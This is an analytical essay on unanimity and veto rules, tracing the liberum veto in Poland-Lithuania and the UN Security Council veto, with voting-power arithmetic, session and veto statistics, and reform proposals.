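A rule may survive because people like it or because those who dislike it cannot change it. If members find it equally bad when the group acts against their wishes and when it fails to act as they want, simple majority serves them best overall, and requiring unanimity to change it protects a good rule. If unwanted action is much worse, the same requirement could protect a bad rule. Unanimity for ordinary decisions can also be self-stable, because it survives as long as one member prefers it to every other rule. A member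 who nearly always opposes what the others want has strong reason to prefer it.

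## The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

For more than a century, a single deputy could end a session of the parliament of Poland-Lithuania by calling out "I do not allow". His objection also voided every law the session had already agreed. Many nobles saw this right, the *liberum veto* ("free veto"), as the foundation of their liberty. Neighbouring governments bribed deputies to use it, and Russia eventually made itself the guarantor of the constitution that contained it.

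Poland-Lithuania, known as the Commonwealth, was a union of two states under an elected king. Nobles met in local assemblies called *sejmiks* to choose deputies for the parliament, the Sejm, which normally sat for six weeks every two years.

### From consensus to a single objection

In the early Sejm, an objection usually started a negotiation. According to Choińska-Mika's *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*, deputies sought the "consent of all" by weighing opinions instead of counting them, and tried to persuade opponents rather than drown them out. The Internet Engineering Task Force's rough consensus works similarly.

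Deputies also spoke for their districts. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) explains that a sejmik could give its deputy full power to accept proposals or make his acceptance depend on conditions. A deputy who refused a tax might therefore be carrying out the decision of the nobles who would have to pay it. That was a good reason to listen to him, but it also made compromise harder, because he was not free to change his position.

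At first, an objection stopped only the law in question. In 1611, for example, some proposals failed and others passed. By the middle of the century, deputies treated all the laws of a session as a unit, so an objection to one voided them all.

On 9 March 1652, a Lithuanian deputy named Władysław Siciński protested against extending the session beyond its legal limit and walked out. He had objected only to the extension, but nobody could persuade him to relent after he left, and the session ended without passing any laws. In 1669 another deputy, Adam Olizar, ended a session before its time was up. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a speaker.

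Ten years later, Lithuanian deputies arrived with strict orders to break up the Sejm. *Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się* ("This Sejm began without a beginning and ends without an end") describes their demands as obviously illegal and their orders as contrary to the purpose of a deputy's mandate. The Sejm accepted the objection anyway, and according to the paper, nobody could restrict the veto afterwards.

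### Fifty laws and one objection

Treating all the laws as one decision greatly increased the damage an objector could do. Suppose a session agrees on 50 laws, and each has an independent 3% chance of provoking an objection that nobody can persuade the objector to drop. If an objection stops only that law, 48.5 laws pass on average. If it stops all 50, the chance that any pass is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, and the average falls to 11.

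Bundling can also help people agree. A deputy who disliked one law might accept it for the sake of the other 49, which is the kind of trade Buchanan and Tullock hoped for. But this could work only on deputies who wanted some of the laws. A deputy who wanted none, or whose patron was paying him to stop them, could object to whichever law gave him the best excuse. An objector willing to bargain could also demand more, since everyone who wanted any of the 50 laws needed him to relent.

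Some deputies stopped the Sejm before it considered any laws. They refused to let business begin until, for example, the king had filled vacant offices or Russian troops had left the country. Historians call the right to break up proceedings in this way the *liberum rumpo*. Perłakowski considers it more dangerous than the veto over laws because it kept deputies from reading and discussing the drafts.

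### How many sessions failed

According to the usual figures, about 150 sessions of the Sejm met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them, about a third, passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures, about a fifth of all sessions, to the liberum veto. *Funkcjonowanie sejmu w dawnej Rzeczypospolitej* (Olszewski, 1983) gives a total of 240 sessions, but that figure covers three centuries, so it does not conflict with the figure of 150.

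The figures 53 and 32 differ because a session could fail without a formal veto. King Augustus II recalled the Sejm of 1728 because he was gravely ill, and died during the session of 1733. In 1746 opponents of reform dragged out the debates until time had almost run out, and deputies then refused to continue by candlelight. A count of formal vetoes would omit that session, although its opponents had stopped it just as effectively.

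The averages also hide how much worse things became.

| Sessions | Number | Passed no laws | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Under Augustus III, 1735–1762 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| All others since 1573 | About 118 | About 30 | About 25% |

The last row is the usual totals minus the other two rows, and historians' counts differ. Perłakowski, for instance, names seven successful sessions under Augustus II, while the usual count is eight. The eighth is probably the session of 1712, which passed some laws, adjourned, and collapsed after it resumed.

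His session-by-session account confirms the record under Augustus III. Only the Sejm of 1736, which met to end a civil war, passed any laws. Of the 13 failed sessions, the five from 1738 to 1748 lasted about six weeks each, and most of the later ones collapsed within days.

### The price of a deputy

Because a reform needed the consent of every deputy, a foreign government could stop it by winning over just one. If each of 200 deputies had an independent 1% chance of being willing to take a bribe, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was willing.

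Outbidding the briber would also cost the reformers far more under unanimity than under majority rule. Suppose Russia will spend up to 1,000 ducats to block a law, and deputies will sell their votes to the highest bidder. Under unanimity, Russia can offer the whole sum to any one deputy, so the reformers have to pay 1,000 to each of the 200 deputies, or 200,000 in all. If a simple majority is enough and 150 deputies support the law, Russia has to win over 50 of them and can offer only 20 each. The reformers can match that offer to all 150 for 3,000.

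In practice, bribing one deputy was not quite enough, because an objector needed powerful people behind him. *Liberum veto*, by the historian Mindaugas Šapoka on ldkistorija.lt, describes how an objector's friends hurried him out of the hall to protect him from persuasion and threats. The majority then searched the city for him and posted guards at the gates. Deputies from important districts such as Vilnius sat at the front, where their objections got more attention. The Sejm could pretend not to hear a deputy from Minsk, who sat at the back.

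Foreign envoys could usually find people willing to help them break up a Sejm. In the winter of 1719–20, Russia and Prussia won over the Commonwealth's army commanders, who resented recent limits on their powers, and with their help broke up a Sejm that might have joined an alliance against Russia. From the late 1720s, foreigners could also exploit the rivalry between two great families, the Potockis and the Czartoryskis. For several years, French diplomats had a policy of breaking up every Sejm under the Saxon kings.

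Foreign efforts to break up the Sejm sometimes failed. In 1724 the king came to terms with the army commanders, which defeated Peter the Great's plan. Two years later the Russian and Prussian envoys did not work together, and the Sejm passed important laws.

Polish nobles also had reasons of their own to use the veto. Kazimierz Pac broke up a session in 1702 because he had been passed over for an office. The Czartoryskis ended the Sejm of 1754 because they had profited from the division of an enormous estate and feared the Sejm would annul it. In 1762 Stanisław Poniatowski broke up the last session of Augustus III's reign. He became king two years later and soon tried to reform the Sejm.

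### Ways round the veto

The simplest way to save a session's work was to adjourn before a deputy could void it with a veto. In 1718 the Sejm postponed its remaining business, which preserved the laws it had already passed and kept the deputies in office. The Sejm of 1726 moved to prohibit such adjournments, and no ordinary session passed laws again until after 1763.

A more powerful method was to form a confederation, a sworn and often armed league of nobles that Polish law recognised. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority vote. Nobles used this procedure when the throne was vacant and during wars or internal crises, so the Commonwealth could decide by majority in emergencies throughout the period.

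Its greatest success was the "Silent Sejm" of 1717, which ratified a settlement between Augustus II and nobles who had risen against his Saxon troops. It created a permanent budget for the army, so the soldiers' pay no longer depended on each new session. Perłakowski considers it the most important reform of the Saxon period. But the budget paid for at most 24,000 men, and any increase still had to pass the Sejm. Every attempt to enlarge the army between 1738 and 1748 failed.

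Nobles did not always obey majority decisions. In 1703 the Sejm at Lublin excluded several deputies from Greater Poland, a western region, and other deputies walked out in protest. Those who remained voted to enlarge the army to almost 50,000 men. The nobles of Greater Poland then formed their own confederation and rejected everything the Sejm had done. The old search for consensus had at least given nobles from such districts a reason to keep taking part in the Sejm.

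Some nobles also thought that only a regular Sejm could tax them. In 1710 many deputies at a confederated council opposed taxes for the army on those grounds. *Rzeczpospolita skonfederowana* (Poraziński 2001) quotes one exasperated official, who replied that the Commonwealth would rather perish than break the law.

When the Sejm failed, the sejmiks took the most urgent decisions. In the seventeenth century they levied taxes and raised troops. Olszewski's *Die Landtage in Polen als Träger der Souveränität im Zeitalter der Oligarchie* treats them as bearers of sovereignty while the central institutions were failing. The reforms of 1717 took away many of these powers, which strengthened the central government but left the country with fewer substitutes for the Sejm shortly before it stopped working.

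Councils of senators filled part of the gap. They met when the king called them, voted by majority, and dealt with the army, diplomacy and finance. They could keep the government running but could not replace the Sejm, which still had to approve their resolutions.

### Partial reform and a foreign guarantee

After Augustus III died, the Czartoryskis tried to use one of these workarounds to end the veto itself. *Polskie priorytety sejmowe w reformie ustroju państwa w okresie Oświecenia (1764–1792)* describes how they held the Sejm of 1764 as a confederation so that no single deputy could stop their reforms. On 16 May, Andrzej Zamoyski urged the deputies to replace the veto with majority voting, according to Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*.

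The reforms of the next two years did not go that far. They introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters and banned binding instructions from the sejmiks. Russia and Prussia opposed anything more. Catherine the Great turned to Karol Radziwiłł, the richest man in the Commonwealth, whom she had earlier helped to drive into exile. *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler) describes how she restored him to his estates and used his huge network of followers against the reformers.

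The settlement of 1768 kept majority voting for economic questions but reserved the veto for matters of state. A treaty made Russia the guarantor of this constitution. This entrenched the veto by giving Russia the power to stop the Commonwealth from changing its rules.

The Sejm that accepted the guarantee was confederated, so one objector could not stop it. In 1773 another confederated Sejm, under pressure from Russia, Prussia and Austria, ratified the first partition, in which they took large parts of the country. The three powers had good reason to want unanimity when Poles proposed reforms and majority voting when they needed the Sejm to accept their own demands.

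### Advice from two philosophers

Nobles fighting Russia and the king sent Michał Wielhorski to Paris to seek support. In 1766 he had defended the veto in the Sejm and blamed its abuse on the nobles' declining morals. In France he asked the philosophers Gabriel Bonnot de Mably and Jean-Jacques Rousseau how to reform the Commonwealth, and he came to see the veto as ruinous.

Salczyński (2026) recounts in *Instytucja liberum veto w perspektywie francusko-polskiej* that Mably thought no reform would be useful while the veto remained. Mably rejected the claim that it protected freedom, since it could make any citizen a despot over everyone else. But he doubted that the nobles would give it up at once, and suggested limits that would make it fall out of use. Under his proposal, an objection would not void laws already passed or end the session, and it would need the unanimous support of one thirty-third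 of the deputies, who would have to consult their sejmiks first.

In a Sejm of 200, Mably's rule would require seven objectors. If each deputy has a 1% chance of being open to bribery, the chance of finding at least seven who are is about 0.4%, compared with 87% for finding at least one. A small increase in the number of objectors required can therefore make casual bribery almost useless. The rule would have been much less effective against the Potockis or Radziwiłłs, who could call on many deputies at once.

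Rousseau was more sympathetic to the veto. He wrote that it was not a bad law in itself but had changed from a guarantee of liberty into an instrument of oppression. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, he proposed keeping unanimity for fundamental laws and requiring a three-quarters majority for ordinary legislation, two-thirds for matters of state, and a simple majority for elections and routine business.

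He also wanted to make a lone objector answer for his veto. If one deputy blocked a nearly unanimous decision, a special court would try him six months later and either condemn him to death or grant him public honours for life. This would have discouraged bribery, but it would have discouraged honest objectors too. A deputy who was 80% sure the court would agree with him would still have faced a one in five chance of execution.

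### Abolition and partition

In 1787 Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire, which gave Polish reformers some room to act. A confederated Sejm opened the following year, and on 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto and established majority rule. The constitution also ended binding instructions and declared that deputies represented the whole nation. The historian Richard Butterwick, whose work appears in Szijártó and colleagues' book, traces this change partly to the British Parliament. Ending binding instructions made majority rule more workable, because a deputy who must obey his district cannot easily accept defeat or a compromise.

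Russia invaded in 1792. The next year a confederated Sejm at Grodno, under Russian pressure, undid the constitution and ratified a second partition. A third partition in 1795 ended the Commonwealth.

### What the nobles thought they were protecting

Defenders of the veto feared their own king more than foreign ones. Stanisław Dunin Karwicki, writing in the early eighteenth century, called the veto a pillar of noble liberty. Grzeskowiak (2004) quotes his warning that without it, Polish nobles would be no better off than nobles under absolute rulers. Yet Karwicki distinguished between refusing a law and preventing everyone else from making any, and he wanted to limit the veto severely and abolish the right to break up a session.

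That fear was reasonable. Sweden's parliament moved to majority voting between 1719 and 1723 and governed the country for half a century, until King Gustav III seized much of its power in a coup. Sweden kept its independence, but it differed from the Commonwealth in too many other ways to show what majority voting would have done in Poland.

The economist Dalibor Roháč credits the Commonwealth's institutions with restraining the king and protecting nobles' property and religious differences. He argues that the unanimity rule mainly secured religious freedom and domestic peace while much of Europe was fighting over religion, although he accepts that it was unsuited to decisions about defence. His argument is more convincing for the older custom of consensus than for the later veto, which a religious minority without powerful allies could not rely on. In 1658 the Sejm expelled the Polish Brethren,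 a small Protestant church, and ignored the objection of a deputy who belonged to it. The Silent Sejm also restricted the rights of non-Catholic nobles.

John C. Calhoun, an American politician who wanted the slaveholding South to have a veto over national policy, admired the Polish system. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes his claim that it proved a government could work even when the need for agreement was carried to an extreme. The system lasted a long time, but it protected only people who already had power. Peasants had no deputies, and towns could send only observers. In 1752 two envoys from Kraków spent almost a month calling on 32 influential people to win favour for their city, which had been trying for decades to recover money it had given the king during a war with Sweden. A deputy broke up that year's session of parliament before it passed anything.

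### How much of the collapse to blame on the veto

The historian Władysław Konopczyński did much to shape the veto's reputation. Perłakowski objects that his book, published in French in 1930, presented the Sejm as little more than a centre of corruption and paralysis, and that Western historians accepted this picture too readily. But the contempt was much older. "Polish parliament" became a byword for chaos in many languages, and in 1768, as Kordel notes in *Królestwo anarchii?*, Frederick the Great of Prussia called the country a "kingdom of anarchy", though his own government had helped to keep it that way.

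Historians disagree partly because they study different periods. In the seventeenth century the veto had no secure legal standing, and the Sejm could still act in a crisis. An article in the Polish weekly Teologia Polityczna contrasts this with the view of historians who study the eighteenth century, who see the veto as the main tool for destroying both the Sejm and the country's sovereignty. The table above supports both judgements, since the failure rate rose from about a quarter to more than nine in ten.

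Šapoka thinks that historians overestimate the veto's importance. Sejmiks might refuse to carry out a law even after the Sejm had passed it, and they could make urgent decisions without the Sejm. He doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. The events of 1703 support his point that sejmiks might not obey the Sejm, but they could not fully replace it. A district could pay for some soldiers, but only the Sejm could increase the permanent army, and it tried for years without success.

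The behaviour of the neighbouring powers is strong evidence that the veto mattered. Russia would hardly have worked so hard to protect it if the Sejm had been harmless without it. But Russia also had other ways to intervene. In 1732 it instructed its envoy to organise a confederation against the king if the envoy could not break up the Sejm, and in 1733 a Russian corps of 60,000 men put Augustus III on the throne. By then the Commonwealth had too little money and too small an army to resist.

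Most nobles also supported unanimity for a long time. According to Tazbir (2006), Konopczyński found just over a dozen people who called for parliamentary reform before 1791. The veto therefore survived because nobles believed in it as well as because of bribery, at least until they could no longer ignore the harm it did.

The Polish unanimity rule was also unusually destructive, because one objection ended the session and voided all the laws it had passed. The Commonwealth's collapse is therefore weak evidence against a unanimity rule that stops only the proposal in question, especially in a group that isn't surrounded by hostile armies. It is much better evidence against letting one person block everything when outsiders can pay him to do it. Majority voting might have given the Commonwealth a larger army by the 1740s, but Russia might also have invaded sooner to prevent that.

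## The veto in the UN Security Council

The founders of the United Nations gave the veto directly to the most powerful states, whereas foreign powers had to win over a deputy to use the Polish veto. Five of the Security Council's 15 members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can authorise force and issue mandates that bind every member state, such as an order to stop selling arms to a country, but any permanent member can veto either kind of decision.

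### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, procedural decisions, such as adding an item to the agenda, need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five permanent members to vote yes. But since its early years the Council has let decisions pass when permanent members abstain, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore abstain to allow a decision that it does not want to endorse.

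The exemption for procedural questions is narrower than it looks, because the great powers declared in 1945 that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could then use a second veto to defeat the proposal itself. The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in the Council's early years, but it has long been out of use.

Any seven members, even if none is permanent, can also block a draft by voting no or abstaining, because adoption requires nine of the 15 votes. In October 2026 a Russian draft on Western Sahara received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. Lederer (2026) points out in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States, which cast the vote against, did not need its veto.

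Coleman's measures of power, which treat every pattern of yes and no votes as equally likely, show how much the veto changes.

| Rule and member | Share of patterns that pass | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, no vetoes, any member | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| Present rule, permanent member | 2.6% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Present rule, elected member | 2.6% | 10% | 0.3% |

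A permanent member gains complete power to prevent action but loses four-fifths of its power to initiate it, because the other four permanent members can also block it. Keynes had warned the Americans about this trade-off at the IMF. An elected member loses power of both kinds. It can rarely block a draft that all five permanent members support, since such a draft usually has votes to spare, and it can hardly ever turn a failing draft into a passing one. These figures leave out abstentions, which make the real rule somewhat less rigid.

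### The bargain of 1944 and 1945

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted a plan for the UN in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They agreed that the permanent members should have a veto but disagreed about whether a member could use it in a dispute it was involved in. The Soviet Union insisted on a veto without exceptions, while the Americans and British thought a party to a dispute should not vote on it. The plan therefore left the voting rule blank.

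Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council recommended ways to settle it peacefully, but could still vote on sanctions or force. The great powers could therefore veto coercive measures against themselves.

Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, especially its use to block peaceful settlement, which would not require anyone to fight. The great powers answered that even an investigation could lead to a chain of events ending in enforcement. In a joint statement, they argued that permanent members "could not be expected, in the present condition of the world" to take on the duty of keeping the peace under decisions they had not agreed to. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, describes how the American senator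 Tom Connally ripped up his copy of the Charter after telling delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter.

The smaller states accepted the veto, which many of them disliked, because the alternative was no UN at all. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any Council member could normally block action, so limiting that power to five members still made the new rule less restrictive than the old one.

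### Eight decades of vetoes

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 drafts and amendments, on Security Council Report's figures.

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | Blocked many new UN members early on; has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011 |
| United States | 94 | None until 1970; since then mostly to protect Israel |
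| United Kingdom | 30 | None since 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, all together with Russia |
| France | 18 | None since 1989 |

The United States cast no vetoes in the Council's first quarter-century because it did not need them. Most UN members sided with the West, so draft resolutions that the United States opposed seldom got enough votes to pass. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority and vetoed often. Decolonisation then brought in dozens of new members with other priorities, and since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other member. A state with few vetoes may therefore be showing restraint, or it may usually get the result it wants without a veto.

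The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. From 1990 to 2014 permanent members vetoed 30 drafts, or 1.2 a year, and from 2015 to 2024 they vetoed 37, or 3.7 a year. Drafts about the war in Syria account for 14 of those 37, but even without them the rate would have nearly doubled.

Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Four vetoes followed in 2025, two by the United States on Gaza and two by Russia on Ukraine. By the end of October 2026, permanent members had vetoed at least three more drafts that year. On 7 April, China and Russia vetoed a demand that Iran stop attacking merchant ships and obstructing the Strait of Hormuz. They also vetoed a draft renewing a panel that monitors sanctions on Iran. That draft received 11 votes, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*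 (2026). Russia also vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara.

### Blocks that nobody counts

These totals leave out the drafts that sponsors water down or never put to a vote because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto". According to Security Council Report, it helped prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Nobody can say how often it happens, because the Council usually circulates a draft as an official document only when its sponsors expect it to pass.

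Votes occasionally show what a veto has removed from a resolution. In February 2025 European members proposed amendments to an American draft that called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. One reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the other called for a just and lasting peace in line with the UN Charter. Russia vetoed both, and the Council adopted the draft without them. If the Europeans had dropped their wording in private, as sponsors often do, the record would show only that the resolution was adopted.

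States can also avoid the Council, so an expected veto does not always stop them from acting. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval because it expected Russia, and perhaps China, to veto a resolution authorising force.

Counts of vetoes can also exaggerate the veto's effect, because a sponsor may force a vote on a doomed draft to embarrass the state that will block it. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often come from "the desire to portray the opponent in a negative light". This explanation is convenient for Russia, which uses the veto frequently, but it is still a good reason not to treat every vetoed draft as a lost chance for agreement.

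Permanent members can also veto candidates for secretary-general. The Council recommends a candidate to the Assembly, and that candidate needs nine votes with no permanent member against. Members first test the candidates in secret polls. ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reports that the five permanent members used red ballots on 16 October 2026, and that each of the three leading candidates received two red votes marked "discourage". In the tenth poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes for and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She had two more votes than she needed, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members.

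The veto counts exclude such polls. They include formal vetoes of candidates, but in 1953 and 1996 the Council voted on the post in private and did not name the states that cast the vetoes. The national totals in the table therefore add up to 318 instead of 320.

Elected members also have a veto over some of the Council's work. The Council's public statements and the decisions of its sanctions committees need consensus, so any of the 15 members can hold up a proposal, usually without giving a reason. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) describes how China used this power to keep Pakistan-based militants off a sanctions list. One of them was Masood Azhar, whose listing China held up for years before giving way in 2019. Blocking a proposal is politically easier in a closed committee than in the Council, where a state has to vote in public.

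### Keeping the great powers in, and apart

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN, and they cite the League of Nations as a contrast. The United States never joined the League. Japan had a permanent seat on the League's Council but could not veto findings in a dispute to which it was a party. In 1933 the League's Assembly rejected Japan's case for occupying Manchuria, and Japan left. None of the Security Council's five permanent members has ever left the UN.

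The veto is not the only reason great powers stay in the UN, since membership has other benefits and the UN has no rival. Russia stayed after the General Assembly condemned its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 by a vote that Russia could not block, although the condemnation did not bind anyone to act. The United States has been leaving, or planning to leave, several UN agencies, where it generally has no veto, while keeping its seat on the Council. This fits the view that great powers value a body more if it cannot overrule them, though the Trump administration has other complaints about those agencies.

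Defenders of the veto also argue that the Council must never order a war against a great power. If a majority of the Council could order member states to fight a nuclear-armed state, they would either refuse, which would discredit the Council, or obey and start a world war.

The Korean War shows what can happen when a veto is missing. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began a boycott of the Council because it would not give China's seat to the new Communist government. In June, while the Soviet delegate was away, North Korea invaded the South, and the Council recommended that UN members help to repel the attack. The Soviet Union returned in August and did not try a long boycott again. By the end of the year, American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops. Yet if the Soviet delegate had been present in June, a veto would have protected an invasion, and South Korea might have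 had to rely on whatever help the Americans chose to give without the UN.

This defence justifies a much narrower veto than the one that exists. It covers force against a permanent member, and perhaps sanctions that could lead to such force. None of the drafts that permanent members vetoed between May 2022 and April 2026 would have authorised force against any of the five. The old chain-of-events argument can extend the defence to an investigation of a permanent member's own conduct, but it is hard to see how it could cover most disputes between other states.

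Russia also argues that the veto pushes members to compromise. The veto does give other members a reason to bargain, but its holder can still refuse every offer. In July 2022 Russia vetoed an extension of a UN aid route across the Syrian border, and within days the Council agreed on a version that Russia would accept. A year later Russia vetoed another extension, which all ten elected members supported, and no agreement followed.

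### Shielding themselves and their friends

Critics usually accuse the permanent members of using the veto, a power meant to keep the peace, to protect themselves and their allies. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions on which they have used it since May 2022.

| Who cast the veto | Occasions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 8 | All on Israel and the Palestinians |
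| Russia alone | 8 | Ukraine (2), Syria (2), North Korea, Mali, Sudan, weapons in space |
| Russia and China | 4 | Gaza (2), North Korea, the Strait of Hormuz |

All eight American vetoes protected one ally, so they closely fit the charge that permanent members use the veto to protect themselves or their allies. Russia vetoed two texts about its own war in Ukraine and two about aid to Syria, whose government it was supporting. Another Russian veto ended the work of the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea while they were investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Russia's vetoes on Sudan and weapons in space are harder to explain as protection for itself or an ally.

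Britain and France did the same when they had more to protect. With the United States, they vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with South Africa. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they helped to block a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. But they had let the Council impose sanctions on white-ruled Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, although Britain vetoed other measures, and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977.

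A veto that protects an ally may also stop a bad draft, so the pattern does not prove that every veto was selfish. When China explained its veto of the Iran panel to the General Assembly, it blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and striking Iran during negotiations. But a permanent member can veto a draft without convincing anyone that its reasons are good.

The Yalta bargain contained one safeguard, which required a party to a dispute to abstain. Members observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina complied as late as 1960, when it cited the rule and did not vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine soil. In 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member publicly objected that it should have abstained. Security Council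 Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared similar challenges to their own votes.

More states now want to revive the duty to abstain. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice who counts as a party to a dispute, and sponsors could make clear that a draft concerns peaceful settlement. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) notes that several states circulated an Assembly resolution on the duty during the session that ended in September 2026, but did not put it to a vote. Strict compliance would help less than its supporters hope. It would have affected at most the two Ukraine votes among the 20 occasions, because a state that vetoes a draft to protect an ally is usually not a party to the dispute.

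### A veto over ending the veto

Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A single permanent member, such as Russia or the United States, could therefore keep the veto by declining to ratify, even if the other 192 member states wanted to abolish it. The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania became this firmly entrenched only through a treaty with Russia.

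The permanent members have accepted some changes to the Council. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge it from 11 members to 15 and raise the threshold for decisions from seven votes to nine. Among the permanent members, only China voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. Elected members gained some influence, because a draft backed by all five permanent members now needed at least four elected members' votes instead of two. The change did not affect any member's veto, which probably made ratification much easier.

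Governments have been negotiating further reform since 2009, and for now a different group is blocking it. In an Assembly debate on 26 October 2026, India's ambassador, P. Harish, complained that 17 rounds of talks had produced no outcome because some states treated consensus as a "disguised, de facto veto". IANS identifies these states as Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan and has used procedural moves to stop the talks from adopting a negotiating text. Harish pointed out that the Assembly decision that set up the talks asks for the widest possible political acceptance, which is less than consensus.

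He was right about the wording, and negotiators could start from a text that most of them supported. But the group's fear is understandable. A new permanent seat would probably be as hard to take away as the old ones, so Pakistan has good reason to resist a plan that might give India one. Permanent members who dislike reform also benefit, since they don't have to oppose a proposal that never reaches them. Any text the talks produced would still need 129 votes in the Assembly and then ratification by all five permanent members.

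### Going round the Council

In November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council and was blocking further action on Korea, the General Assembly created a procedure called Uniting for Peace. When a veto stops the Council, nine of its members can refer the matter to an emergency session of the Assembly. The referral is procedural, so no one can veto it. A majority of the Assembly can also call a session. Any resolution needs the support of two-thirds of those voting.

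The General Assembly can recommend action but cannot order states to take it. It can also set up bodies, including peacekeeping missions if the host country consents. It used both powers in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed calls for Israel to withdraw from Egypt and then attacked Egypt themselves. An emergency session called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the vote.

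When nobody has that kind of leverage over the vetoing state, the procedure achieves less. In February 2022 the Security Council referred Ukraine to the General Assembly, its first use of the procedure in 40 years. The Assembly deplored Russia's aggression and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The war continued, though the register may one day help Ukrainians claim compensation.

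A rule adopted in April 2022 requires the General Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, unless an emergency session takes up the matter. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rule does not oblige a state that casts a veto to explain itself, but every state that did so through the end of 2025 chose to give an explanation.

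Of the 20 occasions on the United Nations University list, 14 led to such debates, none of which ended in a resolution. The Assembly dealt with the other six in emergency sessions. After the April 2026 veto on the Strait of Hormuz, the Assembly's president urged members to propose resolutions of their own, but none followed. Gaston suggests that the Assembly was partly responsible for the missed opportunity, since it has often passed resolutions calling for the kind of steps speakers proposed. In October, at the debate on the Iran panel, the next president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

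The number of vetoes since 2022 shows that having to give reasons in public does not deter a state that cares enough about the outcome. Harish argued that it also shows that the rule has failed, but this does not follow, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would have produced more vetoes under any rule, and nobody knows how many vetoes the prospect of a debate has prevented.

### Promises and new seats

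Other reformers ask permanent members to hold back voluntarily when people face genocide or other mass atrocities. In 2001 an international commission proposed that permanent members should not veto military intervention to protect people unless their own vital interests were involved. That exception would have covered many of the cases where they most want a veto. When world leaders endorsed a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, they still left out any call for restraint, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. In 2012 five small states proposed a General Assembly resolution calling for restraint. They withdrew it after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed two-thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority.

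Two voluntary pledges date from 2015. France and Mexico lead the first, which 107 states support, but France is the only permanent member that does. The second is a code of conduct backed by 130 states, including France and Britain, which promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end mass atrocities. The code also applies to elected members, though seven of them could still defeat such a draft by abstaining.

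Britain and France are the only permanent members that signed, and neither has cast a veto since 1989, so the pledges have yet to change a vote in the Council. The pledges might still stop them from using the veto again, and they make a veto during a massacre more embarrassing for the other permanent members. But those members refused to sign, so they break no promise when they block a ceasefire.

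Enlarging the Council could make deadlock worse if the new members had vetoes. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have proposed six new permanent seats. If each state with a veto independently blocked 5% of the drafts that otherwise had enough votes, 77% of those drafts would pass with five vetoes, but only 57% with 11. The real effect would depend on the new members' interests. By Tsebelis's reasoning, a new member whose views lay between those of the existing five would not block any additional drafts. India, however, would probably veto drafts on Kashmir that none of the five opposed.

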